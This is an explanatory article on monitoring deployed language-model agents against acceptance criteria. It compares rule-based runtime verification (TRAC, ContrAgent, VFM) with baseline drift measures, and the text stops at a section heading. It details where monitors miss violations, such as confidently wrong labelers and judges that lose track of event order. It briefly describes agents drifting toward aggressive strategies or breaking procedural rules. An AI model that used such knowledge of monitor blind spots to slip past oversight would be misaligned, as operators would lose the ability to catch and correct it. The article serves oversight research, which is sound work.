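# Monitoring language-model outputs against acceptance criteria: what "drifting" means and how often monitors are wrong

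## What a conformance monitor checks and what its three states are meant to say

A conformance monitor is a program that checks a deployed language model's outputs against written acceptance criteria and reports whether the system still meets them. An acceptance criterion is a condition on an output or a sequence of outputs. For example, a company might require that its customer service assistant never disclose account data to a third party. Applying many criteria to many outputs produces thousands of separate decisions, which the monitor can condense into one label for the whole system. One set of labels is aligned, drifting and violated. "Aligned" here means only that the outputs meet the written criteria, not that the system's goals are aligned with human values.

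"Violated" is the easiest label to define, because an auditor can point to the criterion and the output that broke it. "Drifting" has at least four meanings. It can mean that the monitor cannot yet determine whether a criterion is met, that outputs have changed since an earlier sample, that a violation will probably occur, or that the system is moving away from what its owners asked of it. An operator who sees the word on a dashboard may therefore not know whether to wait, look for a cause, stop the system or rewrite the criteria.

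### The parts of a monitor

For example, a retail company might use an assistant to handle customer inquiries. Each week, the company samples 200 customers and passes their conversation records to a monitor. One criterion is hard, which means the assistant may never break it. It must not disclose account data to anyone but the account holder. Another is soft, which means the assistant may break it up to a stated rate. It should tell each customer the next step, and the company tolerates failures with 5% of the weekly sample, or ten customers.

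Criteria like these have to be decidable from the record. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model that checks many criteria at once, each phrased as a yes/no question that a human auditor could answer from the record alone. For example, an auditor could check whether a response cites the regulation it applies. Somebody must first break a broader rule, such as complying with all relevant securities regulations, into smaller questions. The monitor checks only those questions, so it misses any requirement they leave out. Pitis and colleagues estimate that New York City's MyCity chatbot was subject to over 2,000 distinct rules, so the work of breaking them down can be extensive.

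People choose the criteria, and the monitor applies them. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, calls the criteria prescriptions and treats monitoring as a technical operation that assigns no value of its own. Onnes also distinguishes monitoring from anomaly detection. An anomaly detector compares outputs with a model of what usually happens, built from data, whereas a monitor compares them with a prescription of what ought to happen. An anomaly detector can therefore flag an acceptable output because it is unusual and miss an unacceptable one because it is common.

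The monitor reads the trace of one run, an ordered record of the customer's messages, the assistant's replies, any tool calls (such as looking up an order or sending an email) and their results. The final reply alone is not enough. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, points out that a correct answer may conceal an unsafe action taken on the way to it. The source of the facts in the trace also matters. In an example from *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a language model handles a computer incident, but ordinary application code supplies the facts the monitor relies on, such as whether a human approval is valid. Either a missing or a stale approval blocked the destructive repair, and the model's own notes did not affect the decision.

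A verdict is the monitor's decision on one criterion for one output or trace. Plain code can reach some verdicts, such as whether an email address belongs to the account holder. Others need a judge, a second language model that reads the trace. Pitis and colleagues allow three answers: yes, no and not applicable. They note that "not applicable" covers two cases. The criterion may not concern the conversation, as when it requires a next step but the customer only wants to say thank you. Or the trace may lack the information to settle it, as when the reply refers to an attachment that nobody logged. An operator can ignore the first case, but the second may need human review.

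A soft criterion also needs a window, which is the set of recent outputs in which the monitor counts breaches. Chopra (2012), in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, shows why with a purchasing system that must order goods within two days "in 60% of the instances". Chopra argues that this requirement is meaningless because nobody has specified which instances to count. Adding "each month" lets an observer check it. For the assistant, the condition is k/n ≤ 0.05 in each week, where k is the number of breaches among n sampled customers. The choice of window can change the result. If the assistant fails 14 customers in one week and two in each of the next three, the first week breaks the limit at 7%, but the four weeks together come to 20 in 800, or 2.5%, which is well within it.

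The state is the label that the monitor reports for a window or a run. It differs from a verdict in kind as well as in scale. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes the step from verdict to state as a change of question, from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?" In Xie's notation, each completed interaction t yields a score Z_t, which might measure reliability or safety. The monitor computes a statistic W_t from all the scores so far and raises an alarm at the first moment when it exceeds a threshold b:

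τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : W_t(Z_1, …, Z_t) > b}

No single score determines the monitor's state, because W_t depends on the whole history. Similarly, a single reply can be chatty, wrong or forbidden, but it cannot be drifting, because drift is a change from something earlier. The sequence need not span weeks, since the steps within one trace also form a sequence, and some authors use "drift" for changes across those steps.

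With hard criteria, the verdict is more directly related to the state. Chopra observes that a single late order violates a requirement that every order be on time, but a punctual order satisfies it only for that instance, because there is no limit on the number of future orders. Similarly, one disclosure of account data is enough for "violated", but no number of clean conversations proves that the assistant will never disclose any, so "aligned" always means aligned so far.

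The response comes last. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, separates verification, which determines whether a plan satisfies a specification, from enforcement, which covers what happens once verification finds or anticipates a violation. Xie lists recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and the suspension of one feature as possible responses to an alarm. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, the company's monitor can stop an agent's conversation, but a flag means only that the actions need review and does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions. If operators respond to "drifting" the same way they respond to "violated", or do nothing, two states would serve them as well as three.

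### Three older practices

Requirements monitoring was the first of these ideas to appear in software engineering. Chopra credits Fickas and Feather with observing that requirements still have a role once a system is running. The engineers' assumptions may stop holding, or the program may contain mistakes, and someone then has to notice the violation and correct it. Chopra's own paper argues against a later idea, that systems which adapt to their surroundings need "flexible" requirements with degrees of satisfaction. In his account, a stakeholder either observes what he wanted or does not, and a requirement that gives him no basis to judge is a poor one. If Chopra is right, a criterion is either met or broken, and "drifting" must describe something other than how well the assistant meets it today, such as a trend, a forecast or a gap in the evidence.

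Runtime verification is a related, more mathematical method that checks the trace of a running program against a property written in a formal language. Some versions allow a verdict of "not yet decided". *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a tool called TemporalGuard that applies this method to language models. The tool treats a conversation as a trace, turns its messages into statements that are true or false, and checks them against rules about the past written in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. This works well for the assistant's rule on account data but not for its 5% limit, because the Boolean form of the logic cannot compute a rate over a rolling window. For such properties, *SoK* recommends languages with numerical aggregation.

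This use of "drift" comes from machine learning. Suppose a bank trains a classifier to predict from an application x whether the applicant will repay, which is the label y. Data drift is a change in the distribution of x, for example when younger people start to apply. Concept drift usually means a change in the relation between x and y, for example when the same sort of applicant starts to default more often. Usage varies, however. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* mostly avoids the term "concept drift" because other authors had applied it to different kinds of change. *Concept Drift Detection Through Resampling* applies it to changes in the loss, a measure of the classifier's errors, but acknowledges that this is not the standard definition.

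Engineers monitoring a classifier can compare its predictions with the true labels when those arrive and track the error rate. This is harder with a generative system. Two replies to a customer may have almost no words in common and both be acceptable, so a change in the text is not evidence of a change in quality. The same prompt can also produce different outputs, so two samples from an unchanged assistant will differ somewhat. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, gives this variability as one reason why tests before release are not enough. Labels are also seldom available after deployment, and the literature collected in the NIST report describes them as late, expensive or missing altogether. A judge can assess outputs without labels, but its verdicts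 are themselves predictions and may be wrong.

Deployed language models also have more sources of drift. Xie notes that traditional concept drift concerns the data or the relation between inputs and labels, whereas a deployed language model may change its behaviour because of a new model version, a revised document collection, different tools, user feedback or a new refusal policy. For the retail assistant, a supplier's update on a Tuesday night could alter every reply on Wednesday even if customers' questions stayed the same.

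Little is known about how well existing monitors cope with this. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report an evaluation in live production. The reviewers find that the evidence for generative AI is mostly practitioner literature and vendors' claims.

### Where the three labels come from

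No published standard appears to define "aligned, drifting, violated" as a set. The labels stand for a family of broadly similar schemes that use different names and, more importantly, different criteria for placing a system in the middle state.

The closest precedent is intent-based networking, in which an administrator states a goal, the intent, and a computer network works out how to achieve it. *Intent-Based Networking* (2022), an informational document from the Network Management Research Group of the Internet Research Task Force, describes intent drift as a gradual change in which a system that initially met the intent comes to meet it less effectively or not at all. That definition covers two of the three labels, because a network that has become less effective may still meet its intent, while one that no longer meets it has plainly failed. The document also calls for systems to detect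 drift when it "occurs or is about to occur", which means forecasting drift as well as detecting it.

*Predictive Intent Maintenance with Intent Drift Detection in Next Generation Networks* (Muonagor, Bensalem and Jukan, 2024) separates the stages more clearly. In its example, an intent lowers a network's delay from 4t to t milliseconds. The delay stays near t for about 75 minutes (fulfilment), fluctuates upward for an hour and a half (drift), and then returns to 4t (failure). This is effectively the three-state scheme, and it works because delay is a single number and lower is better, whereas the tone of a customer-service reply has no such scale.

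Muonagor and colleagues define drift as degradation on the way to failure, but several of the algorithms they compare test for change rather than degradation. They signal drift when new measurements of network traffic fall into more clusters than the old ones did, so they would also respond if traffic became more varied without the network coming any closer to failure.

Recent schemes for AI agents, meaning language models that act through tools, show the same spread:

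- *Recursive Governance* (2026) has the states Within Bounds, Soft and Hard, and assigns them by the ratio of an agent's measured drift to a threshold. In a simulation ten agents came out Within Bounds, seven Hard and none Soft, so the trial never exercised the middle state.
- *SafetyDrift* (2026) includes the states MILD and VIOLATED among those an agent can pass through. Its monitor raises a flag at MILD, typically three to four steps before the violation, and the middle label there acts as a prediction.
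- *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) selects legal provisions by asking whether each could directly establish a violation if an agent showed one of the listed "drift behaviours". Drift in this usage is already a breach, and no middle state remains.

A machine-learning variant sets two thresholds on a classifier's error rate, a warning level and a higher drift level. Its "warning" state, not its "drift" state, corresponds to "drifting", the state between aligned and violated.

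### Who asks for drift monitoring

Public bodies have begun to ask for this kind of monitoring but have not settled on a vocabulary for it. NIST AI 800-4 catalogues problems and sets no binding requirements. It is based on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A conformance monitor falls under both functionality, which covers checks on whether a system continues to work as intended, and compliance, which covers checks against laws, standards and guidelines.

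Rao and colleagues name tracking drift as one purpose of monitoring and list detecting it as a functionality barrier. The literature they cite there concerns data drift, a shift in the distribution of data between the periods before and after deployment, while workshop participants ask how to tell when a model has become "stale". Elsewhere, a participant uses "interpretive drift" to mean a change in how users behave. Participants also wanted baselines, and then "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. The report gives no numbers, which is reasonable for a survey of open problems, but operators have to set their own.

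The Australian Government imposes a stronger obligation. An addendum on agentic AI to its AI technical standard states that agencies must continuously monitor individual agents and their interaction with the environment. Monitoring for "goal drift" and ensuring that an agent's behaviour stays consistent with set goals and objectives is optional, as one item in a list of what this "may include". The list has separate items for adherence to predefined rules and permissions and for unexpected behaviour patterns, so goal drift is evidently meant to be something other than a broken rule or a surprising output. But the statement gives no definition, measure or threshold for goal drift, so two agencies could follow the text faithfully and build monitors that disagree.

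### Four situations

The retail assistant can run into each of these ambiguities. In the four situations below, it has broken no criterion so far, and whether each situation counts as "drifting" depends on how the word is defined.

In situation A, the assistant's tone becomes chatty over some weeks, with jokes and exclamation marks in replies that used to be dry. No criterion covers tone, and customers still get correct answers and a next step. *Formal Specification and Runtime Enforcement for Reliable Autonomous AI Agents* gives a very similar example of gradual deviation, a support agent that becomes more casual, but lists it in the same sentence as inventing product features and releasing information that the agent should withhold. A company could be alarmed by those two problems and not mind the jokes.

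Situation B concerns the soft criterion. The assistant failed to name the next step for 4 of the 200 sampled customers last week and for 8 this week. The failure rate doubled from 2% to 4% but is still under the 5% limit. On Chopra's strict reading, the requirement was met in both weeks, so its status has not changed. A manager comparing the two rates may feel that something has changed, and may also wonder whether four more failures in a sample of this size are meaningful.

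Situation C takes place within a single run. The assistant has looked up a customer's account data and next starts an email. Emailing the account holder would be ordinary service, but emailing the data to anyone else would break the hard criterion. The trace does not yet contain a recipient or any text.

In situation D the assistant obeys every written criterion, but it used to write only to the customer who had asked and now also writes to the courier and other members of the household. It never includes account data in these messages, and the matter often gets resolved sooner. The company never wrote a criterion about recipients because nobody expected the assistant to write to these people. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) builds part of a benchmark for monitors around this type of gap, where the task requirements leave consequential behaviour unspecified, and takes its examples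 from software engineering. A monitor that has only the written criteria has nothing to compare the new recipients against, so it will report the assistant as aligned.

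## The rule-based view: between met and violated there is only "not yet decided"

Runtime verification gives "drifting" its narrowest meaning. Each verdict depends only on the written criteria and the trace. The trace either shows that the system has met or violated a criterion, or does not yet contain enough evidence to tell. A state between met and violated therefore means only that evidence is missing, not that something seems to be going wrong.

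The argument for this view is that operators can act on its verdicts. A "violated" verdict comes with a criterion and a step in the trace, and an undecided one comes with a description of what is missing, such as a confirmation that the assistant has not yet sent. Two people who apply the same rule to the same record also get the same verdict, so the company can defend it to a customer or a regulator without justifying a baseline or a threshold. Labeling an output "worse than usual" means treating a change as a problem before anyone has stated what would be wrong with it. The rule-based view also fits Chopra's argument that a stakeholder either observes what he wanted or does not.

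### From three verdicts to four

A monitor has only the part of a trace that has already happened, but a rule may concern what comes later. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) therefore uses three verdicts, adopted from Andreas Bauer and colleagues. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the rule, "violated" if every possible continuation breaks it, and "not violated or satisfied yet" otherwise.

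The form of a rule determines which verdicts a monitor can reach while the conversation continues. It can find that a ban, such as the one on disclosing account data, has been violated, but never that it has been met. If the rule is that the assistant must name the next step at some point, the monitor can only find that it has been met, because one such message satisfies the rule and no unfinished conversation breaks it. For "Every refund is followed by a confirmation", the monitor can reach neither verdict, because a missing confirmation may still come and the assistant may always issue another refund and forget to confirm it. A three-valued monitor is therefore useless for this rule, even though it correctly returns "not yet decided" from the first message to the last.

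Four-valued verdicts divide the middle. The monitor works out what the verdict would be if the trace stopped now. If the trace so far satisfies the rule, the verdict is "presumably true", and if it does not, "presumably false". Plain "true" and "false" remain for cases that no continuation can change. In temporal logic the refund rule is G(refund → F confirm), where G means "always" and F means "now or at some later point". A short session runs as follows:

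| Step | Event | Three-valued verdict | Four-valued verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant looks up the order | not yet | presumably true |
| 2 | The assistant issues the refund | not yet | presumably false |
| 3 | The assistant sends the confirmation | not yet | presumably true |
| 4 | The session ends | satisfied | true |

If the session ends right after step 2, the assistant has violated the rule. The monitor has not estimated a probability, although the word "presumably" suggests one. Every refund puts the rule into "presumably false" for a while, even if the assistant confirms the refund a second later, so a dashboard that displayed this verdict as "drifting" would keep switching to "drifting" on a healthy system.

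The formula is also looser than the English sentence. A single confirmation at the end of a session satisfies it for three refunds, because it comes after all three. A company that wants one confirmation per refund has to write a rule with a counter. It can also set a deadline, so that a trace can violate the rule before it is finished. In a cooking game that Alamdari and colleagues use as one of their test environments, an agent may take the knife only if it chops, slices or dices something within the next four steps. If it does none of these, the monitor has to report a violation at the fourth step and not earlier.

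### TRAC: from text to propositions to a verdict

A formula applies to propositions, while a language model produces text. TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), the system that Alamdari and colleagues present, divides the work accordingly. At each step a labeler reads the conversation so far and lists the propositions that are true, such as "refund" or "confirm". The labeler can be ordinary code, a trained classifier or a language model. An algorithm called progression then rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the trace must satisfy. For the two operators in the refund rule, it works like this:

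prg(G φ, σ) = prg(φ, σ) ∧ G φ

prg(F φ, σ) = prg(φ, σ) ∨ F φ

Here σ is the set of propositions that are true at the current step. If σ contains a refund but no confirmation, the refund rule becomes F confirm ∧ G(refund → F confirm), which means "a confirmation is due, and the rule continues to apply". A confirmation removes the first part. The verdict is "violated" if the whole formula reduces to False and "satisfied" if it reduces to True. Each time the formula changes, TRAC stores the step number, the input, the output, the propositions and the new formula. An auditor can use this record, called the witness, to see which step led to the verdict and which propositions the labeler reported at that step.

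Alamdari and colleagues prove that, with a perfect labeler, TRAC is sound: it returns "violated" only when no continuation could satisfy the rule, and "satisfied" only when none could break it. The rewriting can occasionally return "not yet" when the trace has already decided the outcome, though they cite an argument that this is rare with real specifications.

The experiments compare TRAC with language-model judges on the logs of language-model agents in three simulated environments, which are a delivery problem with 20 packages, the cooking game and a school-science game. The judges read the log and the rules in ordinary language and had to name every violation. TRAC used the same language models, but only as labelers. It found violations more reliably than the judges did, and even with small labelers it beat the largest models judging alone. Telling the judges which propositions were true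 at every step did not reliably help them. They therefore seem to have difficulty reasoning about the order and timing of events, not only recognising the events.

A second experiment isolated this difficulty by having models read synthetic lists of random events, such as a red oval alongside a deer, and judge whether event A occurred and event B followed it. Smaller models began to fail when about ten steps separated A from B, and fell to near chance as the gap grew. Frontier models handled this rule but degraded in a similar way on a nested rule with 16 alternative sequences. This is a good reason to let code track the order of events in a customer-service log, where a refund and its confirmation may be hundreds of messages apart.

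The first comparison favours TRAC in one respect. The reference verdicts come from running TRAC itself with perfect labels, so if a formula misstated its English rule, the error would not count against TRAC, but a judge that read the rule correctly would lose points. The strongest judges in that comparison, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

### Obligations that are still pending

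In its basic form, TRAC only reports an open obligation. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which also intervenes. It checks an agent's tool calls against contracts, each of which pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the limit is $42 and the agent proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent rejects the call before the refund is paid.

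ContrAgent computes four-valued verdicts internally but reports only three values. A contract is IDLE once its assumption has permanently failed, FAIL once its guarantee has permanently failed while the assumption has not, and ACTIVE in all other cases. ACTIVE covers both an agent that still has to give a confirmation and one with no outstanding obligations, and a session that finishes without fault stays ACTIVE. Reading ACTIVE as "drifting" would therefore mislabel nearly every healthy run.

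How ContrAgent treats a pending obligation depends on its deadline. If a contract requires a particular tool call as the next action, ContrAgent tells the agent so and rejects anything else. The refund rule has no deadline, so ContrAgent lets the agent continue and, at the end of the session, sends it a message that the confirmation is still outstanding. If the agent still does not send the confirmation, the contract becomes FAIL.

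Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark with seven simulated service domains such as a bank, a hotel and a library. Its written procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. Without any safeguard, the agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, completed 91% of the permitted tasks and held back on 32% of the forbidden ones. With the procedure in its prompt, it completed 64% of the permitted tasks and held back on 94% of the forbidden ones. The corresponding figures were 24% and 98% when a second language model judged each call, and 90% and 98% with ContrAgent. SOPBench favours explicit rules because it publishes its procedures in a structured form that Xiao and colleagues could compile directly into contracts. Two of the three authors also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of.

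An exact verdict may still concern something minor. On recorded conversations from τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four of its attempts, depending on the domain. When Xiao and colleagues also required that no attempt break a rule, the figure fell to 0% in every domain. Many of the breaches were of one rule, which forbids an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude broke it in 97% to 99% of the conversations it completed successfully. A monitor that reports each of these breaches is right, but a company might reasonably decide to delete the rule.

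### Many criteria in ordinary language

Few companies will write their criteria in temporal logic. The verifier by Pitis and colleagues, called VFM, accepts yes/no questions instead and returns the probabilities of yes, no and not applicable for each. It processes the trace once and uses a mask to keep the questions from influencing one another, so adding a criterion does not change the verdict on any other. A version with four billion parameters checks 1,000 criteria against a trace of about 4,000 tokens in 1.8 seconds. VFM has no mechanism for tracking events over time, but Pitis and colleagues suggest that it could serve as TRAC's labeler.

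The questions should be atomic, each asking about one property. If a rule requires the assistant to apologise for a late parcel and offer a refund, a single "no" doesn't show which part it missed. Pitis and colleagues measured the effect of splitting rules on DynaBench, a set of 543 test dialogues with about 14 rules each. GPT-5.4 first split the rules into an average of 1.52 questions each. When an earlier version of the verifier received the whole rules instead, its F1 score fell from 0.850 to 0.727. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violations that the verifier finds. Part of the drop arises because whole rules give the verifier fewer chances to catch a violation. A larger model, Gemma 4 26B, did worse with the split rules, scoring 0.807 compared with 0.922 for the original ones, because it became less likely to report a failure.

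Even for an atomic question, "not applicable" covers two cases. Either the trace does not settle whether the rule was met, which is "not yet decided" in the rule-based sense, or the rule does not apply and needs no decision. Pitis and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the rule applies, but their test sets do not measure whether the verifier can tell the two cases apart. Every "not applicable" label in their regulatory and insurance sets marks a rule that does not apply, and every one in their contract set marks a question that the text leaves open.

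*AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) has a separate verdict, "unresolved", for obligations that the available facts do not settle. In six completed runs, an agent had to produce a document although the person who could have clarified the request never replied. When only the final document was checked, all six runs counted as failures. Under the full contract, one was a violation and five were unresolved, because the missing reply would have determined what the agent had to write. Six runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they illustrate how a monitor without a middle verdict can record a failure by the agent when the requirement depended on a reply that someone else never sent.

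VFM learned from CriteriaBank, a collection of 394,000 labelled examples with 321,000 different criteria. Two language models labelled each example independently, and a third decided when they disagreed. Three of the paper's authors labelled a sample of 75 examples without seeing the models' answers, and the models' final labels matched the human majority on 88.4% of the 69 usable items.

Pitis and colleagues then trained the verifier further on each task. On invented dialogues with criteria from three regulations, the four-billion-parameter version reached 88.8% accuracy, against 83.9% for GPT-5.4. When the test included regulations absent from its training, its lead narrowed, with 77.7% against 75.5%. GPT-5.4 had to guess the convention for when each regulation applied, which the smaller model could learn from its training examples. On DynaBench the verifier scored an F1 of 0.885, above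 the 0.731 of the best version of DynaGuard, a specialised safety model, but below the larger Gemma model. The best F1, 0.946, came from having VFM pick the three rules most likely to have been broken and Gemma examine only those.

### Exact rules and fallible labels

The logic is exact only after a labeler has turned the text into propositions, and TRAC's proof of soundness assumes that the labeler is perfect. In the science game, the models used as labelers got at least 98% of propositions right, but in the delivery problem every model, from a small Qwen to Gemini 2.5 Pro, got only 77% to 79% right. Even if a labeler is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about a 36% chance of getting 50 labels in a row right. Not every wrong label changes a verdict, but with a hard criterion, one false "disclosed" permanently marks the assistant as a violator.

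Pitis and colleagues found a more troubling kind of error in 50 real telephone calls about insurance benefits. Their trained four-billion-parameter models labeled between 19% and 26% of the true violations as satisfied, and VFM assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to most of its false passes. VFM caught at least one violation in 84.7% of the calls that contained any, and having a human review the least certain 30% of all calls would have raised that figure to only 87.4%. This is a serious problem for the rule-based view because its middle state is supposed to mark missing evidence, but a confidently wrong labeler chooses "met" or "violated" instead of "not yet decided".

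Defenders of explicit rules can reply that a judge makes the same mistakes in reading text and adds its own mistakes about the order of events. The witness also makes a wrong label easier to find, and an auditor can then correct it and rerun the formula. *RvLLM*, another framework for checking outputs at runtime, involves specialists earlier by letting domain experts write constraints in a dedicated specification language. Its tests include detecting violations of Singapore's Rapid Transit Systems Act. The framework must still interpret those constraints in the context of each output, so expert authors reduce errors in the constraints, but errors in reading the text remain.

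The best reply is to avoid language-model labelers wherever possible. ContrAgent takes its propositions from the names, arguments and results of tool calls, which code can read without a model, but this limits what it can check. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records with safety labels, ContrAgent flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its alarms were correct. The records it missed were unsafe because of the meaning of what the agent did rather than the procedure it followed. For the retail assistant, this approach can establish who received an email, but not reliably whether a paraphrase in that email gives away account data. The objection therefore has little force against rules about actions but considerable force against rules about what a text means.

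### Where a soft criterion fits

This logic seems poorly suited to soft criteria. Even if the assistant names the next step for 96% of customers, basic TRAC would report the formula "always name the next step" as violated from the first failure onward. Alamdari and colleagues offer a variant that resets the formula after each violation, so the monitor can count violations. Comparing that count with a limit takes only arithmetic, of the kind that *SoK* recommends adding to Boolean temporal logic.

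Counting failures also makes three verdicts possible again: violated, met and undecided. If the limit is ten failures among 200 customers, the assistant violates the criterion at the eleventh failure, even if the monitor has checked only half the sample. It meets the criterion once the failures so far plus the customers still to be checked total ten or fewer. Until either happens, the criterion is undecided.

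Missing evidence can leave it undecided even after the monitor has checked everyone. Gao gives bounds for the share of passes among N records, of which n₊ passed and n? remain unresolved:

n₊/N ≤ pass rate ≤ (n₊ + n?)/N

Suppose 188 of 200 sampled customers got their next step, eight did not, and the other four conversations refer to attachments that nobody logged. The pass rate then lies between 94% and 96%. Since the criterion requires 95%, the result is undecided until somebody finds the attachments. Gao cautions that these are true bounds only if every unresolved case has a definite answer, and that they are not a confidence interval. They describe only the sampled customers.

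Under this scheme, an assistant with a rate of 96% has met the criterion if the evidence is complete. The scheme cannot express that 96% is closer to the limit than 98% was. A defender of the scheme would answer that a company worried about 96% should tighten its limit to 3%.

### The four situations under explicit rules

In situation A, the assistant has become chatty, but no criterion mentions tone and no proposition describes it. The monitor therefore reports "aligned", which is correct on this view. A manager who dislikes the jokes can write a rule against them, and the monitor will then report them as violations rather than drift.

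Situation B, in which failures to name the next step rose from four to eight, is also "aligned" if the monitor could decide all 200 conversations. Three undecided conversations would be enough to change this, because eight failures plus three possible failures make eleven, one more than the limit.

Situation C comes closest to the middle state, since the assistant has looked up account data and opened an email without a recipient. The verdict on the hard criterion is "not yet", as it was when the customer said hello and as it would be if the assistant had never opened the account. Explicit rules therefore give no early warning here, and estimating the danger requires prediction. Early warning may be unnecessary if the monitor can stop the email. A check like ContrAgent's examines the complete call before it runs, so it can compare the recipient with the account holder and block the message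 if they don't match.

Situation D, in which the assistant writes to couriers and household members, is also "aligned". Once somebody notices these messages, the company can write a rule that limits recipients to an approved list, and ContrAgent already has a test for this kind of condition. The company can then run the rule over old traces to find the first message sent to someone not on the list.

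## The baseline view: drifting means the outputs have changed

A monitor that compares the assistant's recent outputs with its earlier ones can detect the new recipients in situation D without a rule about them. The company uses the outputs from a period when it was satisfied with the assistant as a baseline. The monitor reports "drifting" when recent outputs differ from the baseline by more than a set amount. In Onnes's terms, this is anomaly detection.

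This approach is useful because the company has no correct answers to compare the assistant's replies with, so it cannot compute an error rate. It can still count how often the assistant looks up orders, sends emails or hands a customer to a colleague, and compare this week's counts with those from the approved period, without first agreeing on what a good reply is.

Such a comparison may also give a warning before anyone is harmed. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, calls a count of broken constraints a lagging indicator, because it rises only after a violation. He calls a shift in the agent's mix of actions, such as an unusual pattern of tool calls, a leading indicator. Wang, Singhal and colleagues, in *MI9*, a framework for supervising agents at runtime, describe a trading agent that gradually adopts more aggressive strategies while each action looks legitimate. Results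 can also stay stable while the behaviour behind them changes. In an example from *Recursive Governance*, a credit agent keeps approving 73% of applications but for different reasons, which an attacker could learn to exploit.

A baseline gives early warning only if changes in behaviour tend to come before violations, which is an empirical claim. It gives no warning if an assistant discloses account data during an otherwise typical week.

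### From outputs to a distance

To measure change, an engineer chooses a feature of the outputs, such as the type of each action, a judge's score or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text). The monitor computes a distance between the feature's distribution in the baseline and its distribution in the current window, then compares that distance with a threshold.

A common distance for action types is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a distribution Q describes data from a distribution P:

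KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

This quantity is infinite if P contains an action that never occurs in Q, which would happen the first time an agent did something new. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing both distributions with their average M:

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Suppose the retail assistant has three types of action, and in situation D their shares change as follows:

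| Action | Baseline P | This week Q | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Write to the customer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Write to someone else | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The lookups contribute nothing because their share is the same in both periods. For the baseline, KL(P‖M) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.161. For this week, KL(Q‖M) = 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.4) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.075. The average of the two is about 0.118 bits.

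The scale runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no action in common. The value can be read as the average information that a single action gives about which of the two periods it came from. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the unit is the nat, the maximum is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and the example comes to 0.082. Any threshold therefore has to be stated with its unit.

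The choice of feature matters even more than the unit. If the engineer had recorded both kinds of writing as "send a message", the shares would be 50% lookups and 50% messages in both periods, and the divergence would be zero. A baseline monitor needs no rule about recipients, but someone must still decide to record them.

### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Bhardwaj includes this divergence in a broader scheme for specifying how an agent should behave. In this scheme, a contract lists conditions that must hold at the start, constraints on the agent's states and actions, and ways to recover from a breach. Hard constraints work like hard criteria, but a soft constraint allows temporary breaches if the agent recovers within a set number of steps. The example of the support agent that becomes more casual, which resembles situation A, comes from the same paper.

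An agent satisfies a contract with parameters (p, δ, k) if two conditions each hold with probability at least p: it breaks no hard constraint during the session, and whenever it breaks more than a share δ of its soft constraints at once, it returns to within that tolerance in at most k steps. This differs from the retail company's soft criterion, which limits the rate of failures. With k = 1, an agent could break a soft constraint on every second turn and still satisfy the contract, as long as it broke none on its last turn.

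An agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each step has only a 37% chance of complying at all of 100 steps. If a recovery mechanism repairs 95% of breaches, Bhardwaj derives a guarantee of at least 95%. This figure is higher because it is the chance that no breach goes unrepaired, while the 37% is the chance of no breach at all. The chance that every breach is repaired may be what matters for a soft constraint on tone, but an apology does not undo a disclosure of account data.

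The drift score at step t combines breaches with changes in behaviour:

D(t) = w_c (1 − C(t)) + w_d JSD(P_obs(t)‖P_ref)

C(t) is the weighted share of constraints that the agent currently meets, P_obs is the distribution of its recent actions, and P_ref is the distribution from an approved session. The first paper withheld the default weights under a patent claim that has since been withdrawn. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives them as 0.6 for the compliance part and 0.4 for the divergence. A user sets two thresholds on D(t) to separate negligible, mild and significant drift.

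With these weights, the new recipients in situation D produce a score of 0.4 × 0.118 ≈ 0.047 if the assistant meets every constraint. Breaking one of ten equally weighted constraints, with no change in the mix of actions, gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. An operator who sees a score of about 0.05 therefore cannot tell whether the assistant has broken a constraint or only changed its mix of actions. Bhardwaj addresses this by listing the contributions separately, and a dashboard should display that breakdown next to the total.

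### The Drift Bounds Theorem

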